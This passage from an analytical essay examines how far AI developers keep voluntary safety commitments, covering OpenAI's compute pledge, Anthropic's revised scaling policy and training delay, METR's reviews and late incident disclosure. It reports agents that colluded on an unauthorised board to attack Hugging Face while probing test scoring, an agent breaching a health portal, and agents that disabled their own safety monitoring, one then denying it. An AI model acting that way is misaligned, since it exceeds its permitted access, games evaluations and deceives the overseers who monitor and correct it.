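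OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions, but it later told American senators in a letter that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not one team, that it ran over several years, and that OpenAI was still honouring it. In the original announcement, OpenAI did say that it expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports this account. But it also called the new team its main bet, which is hard to reconcile with refusing the team's requests.

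According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year. On the second reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its promise, and by then a fifth of its 2023 computing power will be a small part of what it owns. If its computing power grew twentyfold by then, the whole pledge would amount to 1% of the total.

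The case fits the incentive account closely. The promise attracted attention when OpenAI made it, keeping it would have been expensive, and only staff could see what happened. OpenAI also made it risky for them to talk, because departing employees could lose their shares unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about that provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was fixing its exit paperwork. The public learned about the shortage because a few people spoke despite the risk.

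### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

A clause that makes a safety promise depend on a rival's conduct could make the promise easier to believe. In the example of two competing companies, the worst result for either was to be careful alone, so outsiders should doubt a promise to be careful whatever the rival does. They have more reason to believe a company that promises to be careful as long as its rival is, because both do well when both are careful. The clause also signals to the rival that cutting corners won't win it a lasting lead,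 much as the threat of punishment keeps firms to a slower pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

That depends on each company judging its rivals fairly. OpenAI would decide whether a rival's safeguards were comparable and whether OpenAI's own conditions had been met, at a time when it would gain from a lenient answer. Two companies could each claim that the other relaxed first.

Several developers measure their models' danger against what competitors' models already make possible. Suppose one company releases a model that gives a novice slightly too much help with a weapon. A second company can then release an equally dangerous model and say it adds no new risk, and a third can release one that helps slightly more and call the difference small. Each company would have kept its own promise, but Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry in this way.

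### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, before the Seoul summit made such documents common, and committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with version 3.0, which separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do on its own. The new version relies more on publishing risk reports and inviting outside review than on a promise to pause even if other developers don't.

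*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sets out Anthropic's two main reasons for changing its safety policy. The first was that if Anthropic slowed down while others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

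Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, explained in his own post that he had hoped voluntary policies would lead to regulation that bound everyone, but he thought the political will for it had fallen well short. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it, including if other developers made no similar commitments. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a financial interest in the company.

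The fifth condition, no advantage to rivals, predicts the argument about rivals almost exactly. Anthropic may still be right that a pause by one careful developer would do little good, but its rivals could say the same about themselves.

Karnofsky's point about thresholds is stronger because it applies even to honest people. Suppose a test doesn't clearly show whether a model is dangerous, and concluding that it is would delay the launch by three months. Staff will probably ask for another test, and perhaps a third, until the model looks safer. If a finding of danger only obliged them to publish a report, they could admit it sooner, so a weaker promise could give the public better information.

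### Developers that slowed down

Nine months after giving up its promise to pause even if other developers did not, Anthropic delayed its next model. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, would start in January instead of November. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

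Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter, so if the new model would have raised sales by a tenth, the delay would cost it roughly $800 million.

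The benefit to the public looks much smaller. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and every other developer's work continue. In Gan's model, too, most of the benefit of slowing down requires a rule that binds everyone.

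The delay is still the hardest case to explain by incentives, because Anthropic appears to have given up a good deal without any law or rival requiring it to. Some of its reasons were selfish. Better security protects its own property, and the delay may help it keep the many employees who had signed a letter calling for developers to coordinate their pace. But those reasons would hardly justify losing hundreds of millions of dollars, and the company could have improved its security while training went ahead. Its managers probably delayed at least partly because they think the danger is real.

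In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead". The delay is evidence against the strongest form of that view, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would accept a year-long pause, which would be a far greater sacrifice.

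OpenAI has also paused training, though under more pressure. Altman said the July attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The attack was embarrassing and Hugging Face already knew about it, which made a pause much easier to justify to investors and staff.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that several other developers have also delayed or restricted releases because of their own test results. Companies can reverse such voluntary slowdowns when they choose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September 2026 that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the public needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

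### What METR could see

Anthropic has given METR, the non-profit evaluator, more access than the public gets and let it publish its conclusions, some of them unflattering.

METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

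Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who trusted the published report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and could have learned this only from METR.

METR published a second review in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

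That reason is plausible, since a recipe for faster AI research would be valuable to competitors and possibly dangerous. But the same reason would let a company withhold almost anything important about its progress. METR could at least tell the public that the hidden evidence existed and roughly what it implied. The supervisors of Bear Stearns had similar access to information about the bank's risks, but they neither warned the public nor made the bank change course. METR can warn the public, but it can't make Anthropic do anything, and it depends on the company for access.

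METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This mattered because Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI-driven progress. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

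This is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic declared a threshold crossed earlier than it strictly had to when doing so would not trigger an automatic pause. But METR's criticism may also have pushed Anthropic to do this, and the August report shows that a company can understate a danger even without a pause at stake.

Anthropic let METR publish its review while preparing to sell shares, when a company usually prefers gentle reviewers. This carried some risk for Anthropic, so it was evidence that the company wanted an honest assessment. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers was less reassuring, whatever its reasons.

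### Incidents that became public late

Developers have fewer reasons to report accidents than to publish test results. In 2023 they promised only to "work toward" sharing information about risks with governments and each other, and they set no deadline. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, for the institute's 2026 index, that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of an incident.

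The attack on Hugging Face became public quickly because the victim was another technology company. OpenAI also let METR investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

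In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay looks worse if OpenAI knew about the breach in June than if it found the breach in its records months later. Either way, Australian officials depended on OpenAI to tell them that someone had broken into their system. The two cases fit the prediction that a company reports promptly when the victim already knows and slowly otherwise.

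California law may not have required OpenAI to report the breach. Its 15-day deadline covers only "critical safety incidents". According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, these are limited to four kinds of event. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke deception. An agent breaking into a health portal and doing little damage would probably not qualify.

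OpenAI has since volunteered a lot of information about its agents misbehaving. By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents had then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

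A company that cared only about its image probably wouldn't have admitted that. But the figures in California's complaint imply that the public knew about no more than roughly a third of the incidents OpenAI had acknowledged, and OpenAI had chosen which ones. Outsiders can't tell whether the rest were trivial or the most embarrassing.

### Revising a promise and breaking one

Critics say this record shows that AI developers can't be trusted, because a company that can rewrite a commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient has not committed to anything. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused developers of moving the goalposts. After Anthropic changed its policy, one critic said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and others said people had chosen careers because of it.

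Karnofsky replied that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. It is fair to ask for such examples, and they matter because, on Hawley's account of trust, a company can take on commitments through what its staff tell people as well as through its official documents. If employees assured others that Anthropic would pause, a clause allowing revisions doesn't fully excuse the company.

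Revising a promise in public is still better than secretly breaking it. People can't rely for the long term on a promise that a developer may revise, but an announced change gives governments a chance to replace the promise with a law, and gives staff and customers a chance to leave. OpenAI gave its researchers no such notice about their computing power.

However, giving notice of a change doesn't make the original promise any more reliable. If a company can withdraw a promise to stop just before keeping it becomes expensive, outsiders should expect the company to stop only when stopping suits it. Customers don't seem to have punished Anthropic much for its revision, since its revenue kept growing fast. A company that revises its promise openly therefore avoids the accusation of breaking its word, at little cost.

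The defence also assumes that readers can see what has changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested this by tracing 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' safety frameworks. Where companies published some account of a revision, they fully identified only 36% of the changes that mattered. They described another 34% only in general terms, such as by noting that safeguards had become less prescriptive, and omitted the other 30%.

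Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to just under half. Companies' summaries of the changes did not fully identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write the summaries may simply be more interested in what is new.

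Zhu relied heavily on Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, to classify the changes, and no second person independently checked the classifications. The models' classifications agreed well on which changes mattered but less well on whether a company had properly announced them. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though the general pattern held when Zhu used different models.

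Anthropic is better than most developers at showing changes to its safety policy. It published a marked-up comparison for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu counted 86 changes that mattered in that revision and found that Anthropic's explanation fully identified 28 of them. Anthropic did not mention there that it had removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Karnofsky's public defence of the revision covered the main change, the retreat from pausing unilaterally, but readers would have had to compare the two versions line by line to find the rest.

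Such a change can look small, as in Google DeepMind's revision of its framework. The earlier version had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates", with no number or dates. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.
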